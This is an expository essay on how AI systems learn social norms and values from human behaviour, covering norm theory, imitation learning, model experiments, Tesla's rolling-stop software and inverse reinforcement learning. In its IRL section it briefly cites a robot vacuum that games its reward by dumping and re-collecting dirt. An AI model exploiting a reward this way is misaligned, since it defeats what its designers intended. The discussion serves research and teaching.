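# How AI systems learn values and norms from observed human behaviour

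## What an AI can observe of human behaviour, values and norms

An AI system can learn values and norms from people without being given them as written rules. It may copy recorded actions, infer the goals behind people's choices, observe which conduct a community punishes, or train on what people have written. Engineers use these methods because nobody has written out in full what people expect of one another, and some of those expectations differ from one building to the next. The methods differ in whether they pass on habits, norms, preferences or values, terms that people don't clearly distinguish in ordinary speech.

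A care home can illustrate the difference between behaviour, values and norms. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) imagine a new member of staff who has to work out on the first day where to walk without disturbing residents, how the television channel may be changed and how people queue for snacks. A care robot would face the same task. Suppose that by lunchtime the newcomer has noticed that one man always takes the armchair by the window, that the snack queue forms along the left-hand wall, and that staff carry trays behind the chairs even though the way across the front is shorter. The newcomer has also seen two people speak sharply to a resident who changed the channel in the middle of a programme. A camera could record all of this, but the recording might not show why anybody did it.

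### Habits, conventions, norms, preferences and values

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri sorts such patterns by people's reasons for following them. In *Diagnosing Norms*, the opening chapter of her book *Norms in the Wild*, she defines a custom as a pattern that people follow because it meets their own needs, whatever anyone else does. People put up umbrellas in the rain, for example, and would do so even if their neighbours stopped. A custom is a shared habit, unlike that of the man in the armchair, who sits there because he likes the light and could move to the sofa without anyone objecting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) makes the same point with morning tooth-brushing. Nearly everyone does it and nobody enforces it, so anyone who equates norms with recurrent behaviour will mistake it for a norm.

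People follow a convention because they expect others to follow it and gain by matching them. A snack queue, for example, could form just as well along either wall. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right on September 3, 1967, the change went smoothly, presumably because no driver wanted to stay on the left once everyone expected the others to be on the right.

Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, defines a social norm by two beliefs and a preference. People believe that enough of the relevant group follows the rule (an empirical expectation). They also believe that enough of the group thinks they ought to follow it and may punish them if they do not (a normative expectation). And they prefer to follow the rule if they hold both beliefs. A convention needs no normative expectation. More loosely, a social norm is a shared classification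 of conduct as acceptable or not, which members expect each other to follow and enforce. Any penalty they impose on a rule-breaker, from a frown to exclusion, is a sanction, and one theory treats norms as fundamentally a way of coordinating such punishment.

A norm also changes people's incentives. Suppose two carers share a kitchen and each decides whether to clean up. With no norm in place, each most prefers that the colleague cleans alone, then that both clean, then that neither does, and least of all to clean alone. Each is then better off leaving the mess whatever the other does, so both end up with their third choice, as in the prisoner's dilemma of game theory. In Bicchieri's model, a norm of cooperation changes this ranking. Both cleaning becomes the best outcome and neither cleaning the second best, while letting the colleague clean alone drops to third because it now brings a sanction.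 Each carer now does best by doing the same as the other. Both cleaning and neither cleaning are therefore stable outcomes, so a group can know a norm well even when nobody in it follows the norm.

A preference, in Bicchieri's usage, is a disposition to choose one thing over another, all things considered. This differs from liking, since someone who loves chocolate ice cream but is allergic to it prefers vanilla. A value is something a person or group cares about and would use to judge outcomes and conduct, including their own. Bicchieri treats moral norms and values as unconditional, and her test is whether people accept others' behaviour as an excuse. It is reasonable to defend not paying one's dues by saying that nobody else pays, but few would accept the same kind of defence from a soldier who joined in an atrocity.

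Care homes also have a hand-hygiene norm that most staff break. Haenen, de Greeff and colleagues (2022), in *Hand hygiene compliance and its drivers in long-term care facilities*, sent observers into 23 Dutch wards and told staff that the observers were looking at patient safety in general. Mean compliance was 17% across 1,691 occasions when staff should have washed or disinfected their hands. *Association of environmental surface contamination with hand hygiene and infections*, a study of nursing homes that also used unobtrusive observation, reported 11% compliance before any intervention. Yet when Haenen and colleagues surveyed nurses and nurse assistants from the same wards, 79% agreed that their colleagues strictly followed the guidelines, and 75% said they would call out a colleague who did not. Only 36% of the staff returned a usable questionnaire, and it is easier to say one would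 speak up than to do it. Still, staff seem to hold the beliefs that make up a social norm, even though they mostly do not follow it.

People's actions also do not always reflect their values. *Diagnosing Norms* describes families who would have liked to keep a young daughter in school but marry her off, because the people who matter to them do the same, approve of it and may punish those who refuse. An observer who inferred the parents' values from the wedding would be wrong. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, measured the gap in a milder setting. They took advice-seeking scenarios from Reddit and compared the values that 55 people showed in their answers with the values they reported on a questionnaire. The correlation was 0.4, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. The sample is small, and participants responded to written scenarios rather than acting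 in real situations.

### Policies, rewards and demonstrations

Suppose a robot has to take a tray to the far side of a common room. It can cross in front of the television, which takes 5 seconds, or go round behind the chairs, which takes 12. A demonstration is a recorded stretch of someone's behaviour from which a system learns. In this example, it is a video of a carer who makes the trip ten times and goes round on nine of them. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each situation, or the probability of each action. A system that simply matched the video would learn the policy "go round with probability 0.9".

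A reward function scores situations or actions, and it represents what an agent is after. Li and colleagues use one of this form for the newcomer in NormGym, a simulated community with a hidden norm:

R = R_task − λω

R_task is the reward for doing the task, ω is 1 if the newcomer's move draws a sanction and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the penalty. If each second costs the robot one point and crossing in front of the television always draws a scolding, then crossing scores −5 − λ and going round scores −12. The robot therefore does better to go round whenever λ is greater than 7.

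The policy and the reward function produce the same behaviour in this room but can produce different behaviour in another. Suppose λ is 20 and the robot is in a hall where the way round takes 60 seconds. The copied policy, if it carries over, still sends the robot round nine times in ten. The reward function now favours the short way, which scores −25 including the scolding, over the way round, which scores −60. This is one reason researchers use inverse reinforcement learning, in which they try to infer from people's choices a reward that would explain them.

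### Four kinds of evidence

A system that learns from people has four kinds of evidence to draw on:

- Recorded actions, such as video of staff going round behind the chairs.
- Reactions to other people's actions, such as the sharp word to the resident who switched channels.
- Written text: the staff handbook, letters of complaint, novels, arguments about manners on the internet.
- Feedback on the system's own conduct, such as the scolding the robot gets in front of the television, or the rating a person gives to a chatbot's answer.

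These sources conflict. A robot that learned hygiene from recorded actions in the Dutch wards would skip it about five times in six, while one that learned from the questionnaires would conclude that nearly everyone complies. Reactions help show which rule people support, but they are inconsistent. *Diagnosing Norms* describes an experiment in which the psychologist Stanley Milgram sent students to cut into queues at ticket counters. In more than half of the cases, people reacted very negatively, with anything from dirty looks to shoves. Someone who saw only one of the quieter cases could have concluded that queue-jumping was acceptable.

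Li and colleagues tested how well language models use what they observe. Each model steered a newcomer for 200 steps through a simulated café, shop or similar place, where a red cross marked anyone who broke the local rule. The 50 rules were arbitrary, such as which door to leave by, so that no model could know them from its training data. To pass, the newcomer then had to finish its errands without breaking the rule. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 managed this 55.3% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 44.0%. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the rule, it reached 90.7%, so its main difficulty was finding the rule rather than following it.

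The models' beliefs about the rule improved most after they broke it themselves, less after they saw others sanctioned, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol kept a false belief through 173 moves by other agents that contradicted it, and dropped it only when its own move was penalised. Most human participants reported learning by watching others, or from both others and their own mistakes. A real care home would probably be harder for the models, since sanctions there are rarely public, immediate and marked in red.

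Language models get most of their evidence well before they encounter any such community, in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict each next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the text that actually followed a little more probable. Learning how people behave at job interviews helps the model predict how a story about one continues. In post-training, developers shape how the model acts, typically by training it on demonstrations, which are examples of good answers, and on feedback from human raters or automatic graders about the model's own answers.

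Neither stage takes place in the care home. For this reason, an essay on AI and democracy from the Knight First Amendment Institute objects to relying on pre-trained values alone. It calls for normative competence, which is the ability to notice sanctions, work out which conduct drew them, and adjust. People tend to identify, adopt and enforce the norms of their communities from an early age, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020).

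### Predicting, enacting and holding a value

"Learning a value" can mean three things. A system predicts a value if it can tell what people who have that value would approve of. It enacts the value if it acts in line with the value. It holds the value if the value itself motivates its actions, so that it keeps acting on the value when nobody is watching and when doing so makes its other goals harder to achieve.

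Language models do best at prediction. For *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to get 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. They had 555 Americans rate samples of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and asked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to estimate the average ratings. Its estimates explained 89% of the variation in the average ratings and were closer to them than any single participant's ratings were.

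The comparison slightly favoured the model. It had to guess the average rating, while people gave their own, so a participant who disagreed with the majority counted as inaccurate. Strimling and colleagues reply that a personal rating is also an estimate of a shared standard. That seems right for much of etiquette, but less so where people really differ. The model also made some odd mistakes, such as rating reading in church 2.73 when people rated it 6.43. But these problems don't overturn the basic finding that text alone can teach a system what a population will find appropriate.

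An AI system that states a value will not necessarily act on it. Huang and colleagues gave their scenarios and questionnaire to ten language models and found a correlation of 0.3 between reported and enacted values, slightly below the human figure. The models made nearly identical choices in the scenarios, whereas people's choices varied widely. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar gap. Across 4,941 scenarios, the dialogue that models wrote did not reliably reflect the values they stated, even when they reasoned explicitly first. Auditing and rewriting the finished dialogue helped more than intervening in the reasoning.

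It is harder to establish that a system holds a value, because it can behave well for the wrong reason. One test, suggested by Bicchieri's account of norms, is to change what people expect of each other and see who behaves as before. A robot that maximises the reward function above would fail. If λ were set to zero, it would cross in front of the television every time, because its reward depends on whether it is scolded and not on whether it blocks the residents' view. Many people also comply only to avoid sanctions, and a care home may accept this as long as someone is there to scold. Passing the test would show that a system's conduct does not depend on sanctions, but behaviour may not show whether the system cares about anything in the sense that a person does.

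Any attempt to teach machines by human example raises three questions. The first is how values are transmitted, since a robot can learn neglect from what staff do and the hygiene rule from what they say. The second is which values are worth transmitting. The hand-washing rule is clearly better than the practice, but child marriage also has strong social backing in some communities, so learning what people say one should do cannot be the general answer. The third is whether machines or human norms change faster. Smoking in public without asking permission became unacceptable rather suddenly, according to the encyclopedia's article on social norms. A model trained on text from before such a change will keep the old norm until its developers retrain it or it learns to notice people's disapproval. But developers replace their models often, and many human norms hardly change in a generation, so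 it is not obvious in advance which will lag behind.

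## Learning by copying what people do

The most direct way to teach a machine by human example is to have it copy recorded actions, which engineers call imitation learning. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, is still widely used in robotics. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) traces the method back to 1964. Behavioural cloning is attractive because nobody has to write down what the robot should aim for. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup, which most people can demonstrate but few could specify.

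### How behavioural cloning works

Behavioural cloning treats conduct as a prediction problem. The engineer cuts the demonstrations into pairs, each made up of a situation s and the action a that the person took in it. A training procedure then searches for the policy π that makes the recorded actions as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising this loss:

L(π) = −Σ log π(a | s)

The sum runs over all the recorded pairs, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues use an equivalent formula for current robots in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026). Training a policy this way is ordinary supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that include the right answer.

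The carer went round behind the chairs on nine trips out of ten and crossed in front of the television on the other. Over those ten trips, a policy that goes round half the time has a loss of 6.93 (using natural logarithms), and one that goes round 99% of the time has a loss of 4.70. The lowest possible loss is 3.25, for a policy that goes round exactly 90% of the time. Training therefore favours a policy that crosses in front of the television on one trip in ten, even if the carer did so out of carelessness.

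Outside robotics, the same loss is used to pretrain language models, with pieces of text in place of actions. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) includes text generation among its experiments on imitation.

### Why small errors grow

A robot's mistakes change what it sees next, whereas a program that mislabels one photograph is no worse off when it labels the next. Suppose the tray robot drifts half a metre off the carers' usual path and ends up facing the back of a chair. No carer ever stood there with a tray, so the video contains no example of how to get back. The robot's next action is little better than a guess, and may take it further from anything it has seen.

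Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how much worse than the demonstrator a learner can perform. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1. Let ε be the learner's average chance per step of choosing a different action from the demonstrator, measured in the situations that the demonstrator meets. The learner's average total penalty can then exceed the demonstrator's by up to εT². With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is 10. If each failed step has a penalty of 1 and every other step has none, a learner that matches the demonstrator 99.9% of the time in those situations could still fail on an average of ten more steps than the demonstrator over the 100-step task.

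A simple case reaches this limit. A robot with a 10% chance of a mistake on the first of 100 steps, and no chance of one on any other, has an average error of 0.001. If that first mistake puts the robot in a state it can't recover from, it receives a penalty of 1 on each of the 100 steps, so the expected total penalty is 0.1 × 100 = 10. For a task of 1,000 steps, the formula gives 1,000, so the guarantee no longer rules out failure at every step.

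The obvious remedy is to show the learner how to recover. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed an interactive procedure called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a policy on the demonstrator's recordings.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the demonstrator what to do in each of those situations.
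4. Add the answers to the data, retrain on everything, and repeat.

The learner's mistakes then add about uTε to the total, where u is the most that one wrong action can add if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. If a mistake takes one step to put right, the figure in the example falls from 10 to 0.1. If it takes ten steps, the figure is 1. If nobody can put it right, u is as large as T and the advantage disappears. The comparison also slightly favours DAgger, because its ε is the error in situations the learner itself reaches, which may be harder to get right than the demonstrator's. Still, Ross and colleagues found that DAgger beat earlier methods at steering in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros.

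DAgger needs a person available to teach the system, which is sometimes too dangerous. De Haan and colleagues point out that one can't put a human driver into every dangerous situation a half-trained car might create. So it matters whether learning from recordings alone could do better than the old bound suggests.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) showed that, without interaction, no learning method can avoid the squared growth in general. Foster and colleagues later found an exception when the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation and one rule covers every step, so that each recorded step gives information about all the others. If the learner minimises the logarithmic loss above, its total performance falls short of the demonstrator's by at most about T·log|Π|/n, where n is the number of demonstrations and |Π| is the number of policies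 the learner has to choose between. A task ten times as long then needs ten times as many demonstrations, rather than the hundred times as many required by the older analysis. Interaction brings no further gain in such cases without further assumptions about the policies. The 2010 bound remains correct for a given ε.

People are rarely that consistent. For demonstrators who vary, *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) gives the corresponding rate as T·√(log|Π|/n), so halving the error takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. Robots face a further difficulty because they choose steering angles and forces from a continuous range rather than a short list. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that if the learned policy is simple, errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems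 that seem benign. If the physical system itself may be unstable, no method that relies on recordings alone avoids this exponential growth.

Engineers have found partial fixes. Nearly all leading robot policies now predict several consecutive actions at once, which is known as action chunking. Lazzati and colleagues trained such policies on 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, and found that chunking did reduce compounding error. They also found that a demonstrator's action was easiest to predict from what the camera had shown ten steps earlier, because people react with a delay. Policies that copied this delay by acting on similarly old images did as well as those that used chunking.

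### Copying the wrong cause

A clone can also match every recorded action without responding to what made the person act. De Haan and colleagues illustrate this with a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained on video that includes the dashboard can predict braking very well from the light, so it learns to brake when the light is on. When the network drives, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the car doesn't brake for a pedestrian. A network trained on video without the dashboard has to learn from the street, and it drives better.

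Testing on unseen recordings would normally expose a bad predictor, but it doesn't here because the light and the braking go together in those recordings too. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in which two networks learned to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. They were identical except that one also saw where its own car had recently been. That network predicted held-out human driving better than the other, but when it drove, it covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38). A likely reason is that what a driver did a moment ago predicts the next action very well but is useless for deciding what the driver should do.

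Their own solution is to train one network that can act on any subset of its inputs, and then find out which subset holds the real causes. This can be done by asking a person about the situations where the subsets lead to the most different actions, or by trying the subsets out and keeping those that do well. This took far fewer questions than DAgger. But the problem has persisted, and *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists later cases, including a driving policy that learned from its own speed that a stopped car stays stopped. So far each has needed its own fix or a return to laborious questioning of the demonstrator. Researchers still disagree over whether causal confusion is the right name, since one can also describe these failures as a result of the shift in situations discussed above.

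When a clone learns norms, learning the wrong cause for an action matters at least as much as learning the wrong action. Suppose the care home dims the lights whenever residents watch a film, and the lights are low in every clip where staff walk behind the chairs. A clone may learn to walk behind the chairs when the lights are low. It would behave correctly on film nights but walk in front of the screen when residents watch the midday news. The carers walked behind the chairs out of consideration for the people watching, but the loss measures only how well the clone predicts their route.

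### What children copy

People over-imitate too, meaning they copy actions that serve neither the task nor any enforced norm. The psychologists Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten first saw this when they showed 3- and 4-year-olds how to get a reward out of a transparent puzzle box. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* recounts that the children copied steps that plainly did nothing, whereas chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans skip such steps. *The direct perception hypothesis* mentions a 3-year-old who twisted a useless pin 161 times after a demonstration.

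Adults also copy pointless steps. For *Social Learning in the Real-World*, researchers let people come across a puzzle box without knowing that they were in an experiment. Of 100 people who had watched someone else open it, 84 copied at least some of the pointless steps, and adults did so about as often as children. Of 121 people who had watched nobody, 18 performed such steps.

One explanation of over-imitation is that children misjudge which steps are needed. Another is that they take a pointless step as a sign of how things are done here. The second would make over-imitation useful, since a newcomer to a culture can't see the point of many of its customs. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* reports the view that children acquire conventions and rituals they could hardly work out alone by copying faithfully. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*,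 cite an experiment that helps to tell the two explanations apart. Stefanie Keupp and colleagues (2016) found that preschoolers copied irrelevant actions less when copying had a material cost. A child who thought the actions were necessary should have copied them anyway, but one who took them for a custom could decide that the custom wasn't worth following.

Children are less selective at first about whom they copy. In the dual-process study, they imitated kind and unkind models equally until they knew that the task had more than one solution, and then came to prefer the kind model's method.

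Children also attend more to what adults do than to what they say. In classic experiments that the psychologists James Bryan and Nancy Walbek published in 1970, children watched an adult win prizes in a game. The adult either gave some of the winnings to charity or kept them, and either urged generosity or argued against it. How much the children then gave depended on what the adult had done, and the preaching made little difference. A short session with a stranger is a weak test of preaching, because parents keep it up for years. But a behavioural clone differs from any child in that it learns from recorded actions alone, and its training includes no preaching.

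### Language models among strangers

Wynn and colleagues tested whether language models can distinguish a community's rules from its members' private habits. They put a newcomer, Google's small Gemma-3 4B model, with two established agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5-nano. The three discussed 50 difficult multiple-choice questions, each over several rounds. The established agents followed a hidden norm and shared their reasoning only with those who did the same. If the newcomer broke the norm, they replied "No response." Seeing their reasoning raised the newcomer's score, which gave it an incentive to follow the norm.

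The 48 norms were arbitrary, as in NormGym. One required a check mark in every message, another required the ending "(end)", and others replaced ordinary words with invented ones, such as "drendal" for "and". The newcomer mostly watched at first and took part more as the questions went on.

Memory alone was not enough for the newcomer to learn the norms. Wynn and colleagues gave it a record of its last ten debates, including messages that followed the norm, but its accuracy on the questions stayed below 0.3. The newcomer still rarely followed the norms when this version ran on a much stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet.

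The researchers then added what they call a normative module, a second model that rewrites the newcomer's message before it goes out. They tried four designs:

- Direct Edit rewrites the message to resemble past conversations.
- Infer + Edit first puts the norm into words and then applies it.
- Contrastive compares messages that the group accepted with messages that it refused.
- Theory of Mind also estimates what each member believes the norm to be.

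These modules helped a good deal. The simplest, Direct Edit, had the highest average compliance, at 61%. The choice of model mattered as much as the design. Modules running on Gemma 4 31B averaged 69%, and those on two weaker models averaged about 35%. Compliance averaged 61% for norms that called for one small insertion, such as a symbol, but was only 17% for norms that required using a word an exact number of times.

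Next, Wynn and colleagues gave the established agents quirks that nobody enforced. For example, the norm might be to include a smiley face, while one agent wrote everything in lower case and the other often used exclamation marks. The modules that followed the norm best also copied the most quirks, and many copied quirks more often than they followed the norm. In one case, where the norm was to include a lightning symbol, the Theory of Mind module identified the norm but described it as also requiring a star and the words "side" and "velmish", which were all quirks.

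Finally, the researchers made copying use up words the newcomer needed for its answer. They limited the newcomer to 200 words, told it and the module about the limit, and gave the other agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet. Keupp found that preschoolers in a similar position cut back on useless copying, but the models did not. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest module model, both accuracy and compliance fell by more than 50%, apparently because the newcomer used so many words on the quirks that it had too few left for the answer and the norm.

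Wynn and colleagues conclude that current models imitate well but can't tell which behaviour a group enforces. That describes these systems fairly, though some of the designs were almost bound to fail. Direct Edit was instructed to write a message "consistent with the communication patterns observed in the transcripts", which include quirks. Infer + Edit was given only successful exchanges, so it had no refusals to learn from. Even the Contrastive design's task was hard, because a refused message from a newcomer will usually lack both the norm and the quirks. The Theory of Mind result is stronger evidence, because that design was instructed to look for features present in every established agent's messages. This should have ruled out one agent's habit, but it still copied the habits, though somewhat less.

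A person in the newcomer's place could settle the matter by sending a message with the smiley face and ordinary capitals and seeing whether anyone answers. Wynn and colleagues suggest building systems that check whether the group would have refused a message without a given feature. Larger models may also do better, since the ones in the quirk tests were fairly small, although the much stronger models in NormGym still often failed to find a hidden rule.

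### The car that rolled through stop signs

In January 2022 Tesla recalled 53,822 cars in the United States because its driver-assistance software, then called Full Self-Driving Beta, could roll through stop signs. The regulator's files don't support the conclusion that the software learned to do this by watching human drivers, many of whom do the same.

Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) describes the rolling stop as a "functionality" introduced in a software update on October 20, 2020. It let the car pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph if seven conditions held. The driver had to have switched the function on, the car had to be approaching an all-way stop and already moving at less than 5.6 mph, and every road into the junction needed a speed limit of 30 mph or less. The software also had to detect good visibility, no relevant moving cars, and no relevant pedestrians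 or cyclists. Otherwise the car stopped. The acknowledgement from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2022) also calls it a "functionality", and neither document mentions learning from drivers.

So Tesla designed the rolling stops. The software may well have learned to recognise cars and pedestrians, but Tesla set explicit conditions for rolling and gave it a menu setting. The engineers may have copied human drivers when they designed it. A second recall, in February 2023, covered 362,758 cars. Fortune (2023) lists failure to come to a complete stop among the problems, but again nothing suggests that imitation was the cause.

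Tesla's later software is a better example of a learned rolling stop. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) describes a livestream in which Elon Musk demonstrated version 12. Musk said the previous version contained over 300,000 lines of explicit code, while the new one had learned to drive from video of Tesla drivers and had no explicit code for stopping at stop signs. At one junction the car slowed, rolled over the painted marker and carried on. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team, said only 0.5% of people actually stop at stop signs. Musk said Tesla had trained the system to obey the sign because regulators insisted.

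This is one demonstration and a company's own figure, but it is what we would expect from behavioural cloning. If Elluswamy's figure is right, a million recorded approaches contain about 5,000 full stops, and a policy that minimises the loss on them will stop about once in 200 approaches. To get a car that reliably stops, engineers have to change what it learns from, for instance by giving those 5,000 clips far more weight. They are then choosing the rule themselves and selecting drivers who follow it, instead of copying what drivers usually do.

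However, not every offence by a system that learned to drive from people is a copied habit. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla's system, covering about 2.88 million cars and 58 reported incidents, some of which involved running red lights or driving against the traffic. Few people habitually drive against the traffic, so that behaviour looks more like error than imitation.

The argument for teaching a car common practice rather than the rule is that it makes the car predictable. Drivers expect the car ahead to do what cars usually do at that junction, and they may hit it if it stops dead when they expect it to roll. Tesla now makes a similar argument about speed in *Article 39*, its request for exemptions from European rules. The company says that its system learns to imitate safe, high-quality human driving, and asks that the system be allowed to exceed the detected speed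 limit to suit the surrounding traffic. In 98% of the high-speed cases Tesla sampled, the car was no faster than the median of the traffic around it. Common practice is the right thing to learn where safety really does come from matching others, as it does with a convention.

A full stop at a junction gives the driver time to notice someone they had missed, such as a child behind a parked van. The child is no safer because most other drivers roll through, so that is no reason for the car to do the same. Tesla could reply that its seven conditions for rolling through served the purpose of the rule better than most drivers do, and it knew of no collisions or injuries from the function. But the conditions depended on what the software detected, and a full stop is most valuable when the software has missed something. The clean record also came from a limited early-access group.

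Scale is another difference, because a driver who rolls through a stop sign decides for one car on one occasion, while Tesla decided for every car with the setting switched on. It therefore seems right for a system that copies people to follow a rule that protects others even when most people break it, and to follow common practice where the rules leave a choice open. Speed limits are a harder case, because a car that keeps to the limit while everyone else exceeds it may add a danger of its own. If Tesla wants its cars to exceed the limit, asking a regulator first is better than having them copy the speeds in the training data.

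## Inferring values from choices

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is an attempt to infer people's aims from their behaviour. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an engineer supplies a reward function and the system learns by trial and error to score well on it. Drivers who roll through a stop sign, for example, are presumably trying to save a few seconds without hitting anyone. A system that inferred this aim could apply it at a junction unlike any in its recordings, while one that only copied the drivers would roll through about as often as they do.

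### From actions to aims

Stuart Russell proposed inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng set out the mathematical problem two years later in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. More broadly, Russell proposes that engineers stop giving machines fixed objectives and instead have them treat human behaviour as the main evidence of what people prefer. One reason is that people state their objectives badly. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), which Russell co-wrote, describes a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for picking up dirt and can earn the most reward by dumping the dirt and picking it up again.

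Behaviour also has an advantage over questionnaires, because people give something up when they choose. The Dutch care staff who said that their colleagues followed the hygiene guidelines gave up nothing by saying so. But their behaviour can mislead too. An IRL system trained on data from those wards would probably infer that staff value saving a few seconds more than having clean hands. That may be true of some of them, but others may have forgotten to wash.

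As the tray robot showed, a reward function can still apply in a new place where a copied policy does not. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) credits this argument to Russell. Economists infer preferences from choices for much the same reason. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a study of car ownership in Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had hardly varied, so researchers couldn't learn from past data what a lower one would do. Instead, they used the choices car owners made under the high tax to estimate their preferences, and then simulated other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel could make most Danes better off, raise more revenue from cars and reduce CO2 emissions.

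One difficulty was obvious from the start. A reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour at all, since nothing then scores better than anything else, so an IRL method needs some rule for choosing among the rewards that fit. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to learn good behaviour without settling which reward is the true one. They assumed only that the reward is a weighted sum of known features:

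R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

Each φ describes something about the situation s, such as which lane the car is in or whether it has just hit another car. We don't know the weights w, which express how much the driver cares about each feature. If two policies produce the same average total of every feature, they earn the same average reward whatever the weights are. The carer with the tray, for example, averages 11.3 seconds a trip and crosses in front of the television once in ten trips. If only time and crossings matter, a robot with the same two averages does exactly as well as the carer, no matter how much weight time gets relative to the residents' view.

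Their procedure works as follows:

1. Start with any policy and work out its feature totals.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Train a new policy that does as well as possible under those weights.
4. Repeat until no weights give the demonstrator more than a tiny margin.

A suitable mixture of the resulting policies then performs nearly as well as the demonstrator under the demonstrator's own unknown reward. Abbeel and Ng state that the weights may still be wrong. On a simulated grid with a few rewarding regions, the method needed far fewer demonstrations than three methods that copied actions.

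They also tested the method in a driving simulator, where one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles. After the "nice" demonstration, which avoided other cars, the method gave collisions a weight of −0.077. After the "nasty" one, in which the driver tried to hit as many cars as possible, the weight was +0.234, so the method recovers both good and bad aims.

Two of the other driving styles show what inference can add to copying. In one, the driver stayed off the road on the right and swerved back to hit cars. In the other, the driver kept to the middle lane and ignored the traffic. Both were in collision 6% of the time, but the weights inferred for collision were very different. Of the six weights that Abbeel and Ng report for each style, collision had the largest for the swerving driver and the smallest, close to zero, for the one who ignored traffic. The weights could therefore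 be used to tell a driver who meant to hit cars from one who didn't care, which a count of crashes could not. The method doesn't guarantee the weights, so this example is encouraging but doesn't prove that the method can always make that distinction.

### Choosing better actions more often

Early IRL methods generally assumed that people act optimally. Real people do one thing on Monday and another on Tuesday in what looks like the same situation, and an optimal agent would do that only if the two were equally good. The model now standard assumes instead that people choose better actions more often:

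P(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / Σ exp(βQ(b))

Q(a) is the total reward the person can expect from action a, including what follows from it, and the sum runs over all available actions b. β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 the choice is random, and when β is large the person almost always takes the best action.

Suppose a player in a cooking game has 100 equal chances either to hand an onion to a partner or to keep it, and hands it over 20 times. Dividing one probability by the other removes the sum, which leaves

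P(share) / P(keep) = exp(β[Q(share) − Q(keep)])

Taking logarithms gives Q(share) − Q(keep) = ln(0.2/0.8)/β. With β = 1, the gap is about −1.39, so sharing is worth 1.39 units less to the player than keeping. With β = 2, it is about −0.69. We can't tell from the choices alone which β is right, because a careful player with a mild preference for keeping onions shares as often as a careless player with a strong preference.

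The gap includes the score the player loses by helping, so it can be negative even if the player cares about the partner. Suppose the player loses 2 units of score by handing over an onion. With β = 1, the player must then value the partner's benefit at about 0.61 units, since 0.61 − 2 = −1.39. With β = 2, the value is about 1.31 units. Doubling β, which represents how careful the player is assumed to be, more than doubles the estimate of the player's generosity here.

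Real tasks involve too many situations to solve by hand, so the system adjusts its guess step by step. Suppose it starts by giving sharing and keeping the same value, and so predicts that the player will share half the time. The player shares only 20% of the time, so the system lowers the value of sharing until its prediction matches. With many features, it adjusts them all at once, raising the reward of situations that people reach more often than predicted and lowering the reward of the others. Rawat and Rust report that researchers have applied IRL to 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers trade off factors such as traffic, distance, hills and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%.

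Economists used this formula decades before it became common in machine learning, but they interpret it differently. As Rawat and Rust explain, the economist's decision-maker always takes the best option, but for reasons that the observer can only partly see. Behaviour looks random from outside because the unseen part varies. In the IRL literature, the person's policy is itself random. The difference matters for learning values. If the player shares whenever the partner looks stuck, and the recording doesn't show this, a system that treats the 20 shared onions as noise misses the player's reason for sharing.

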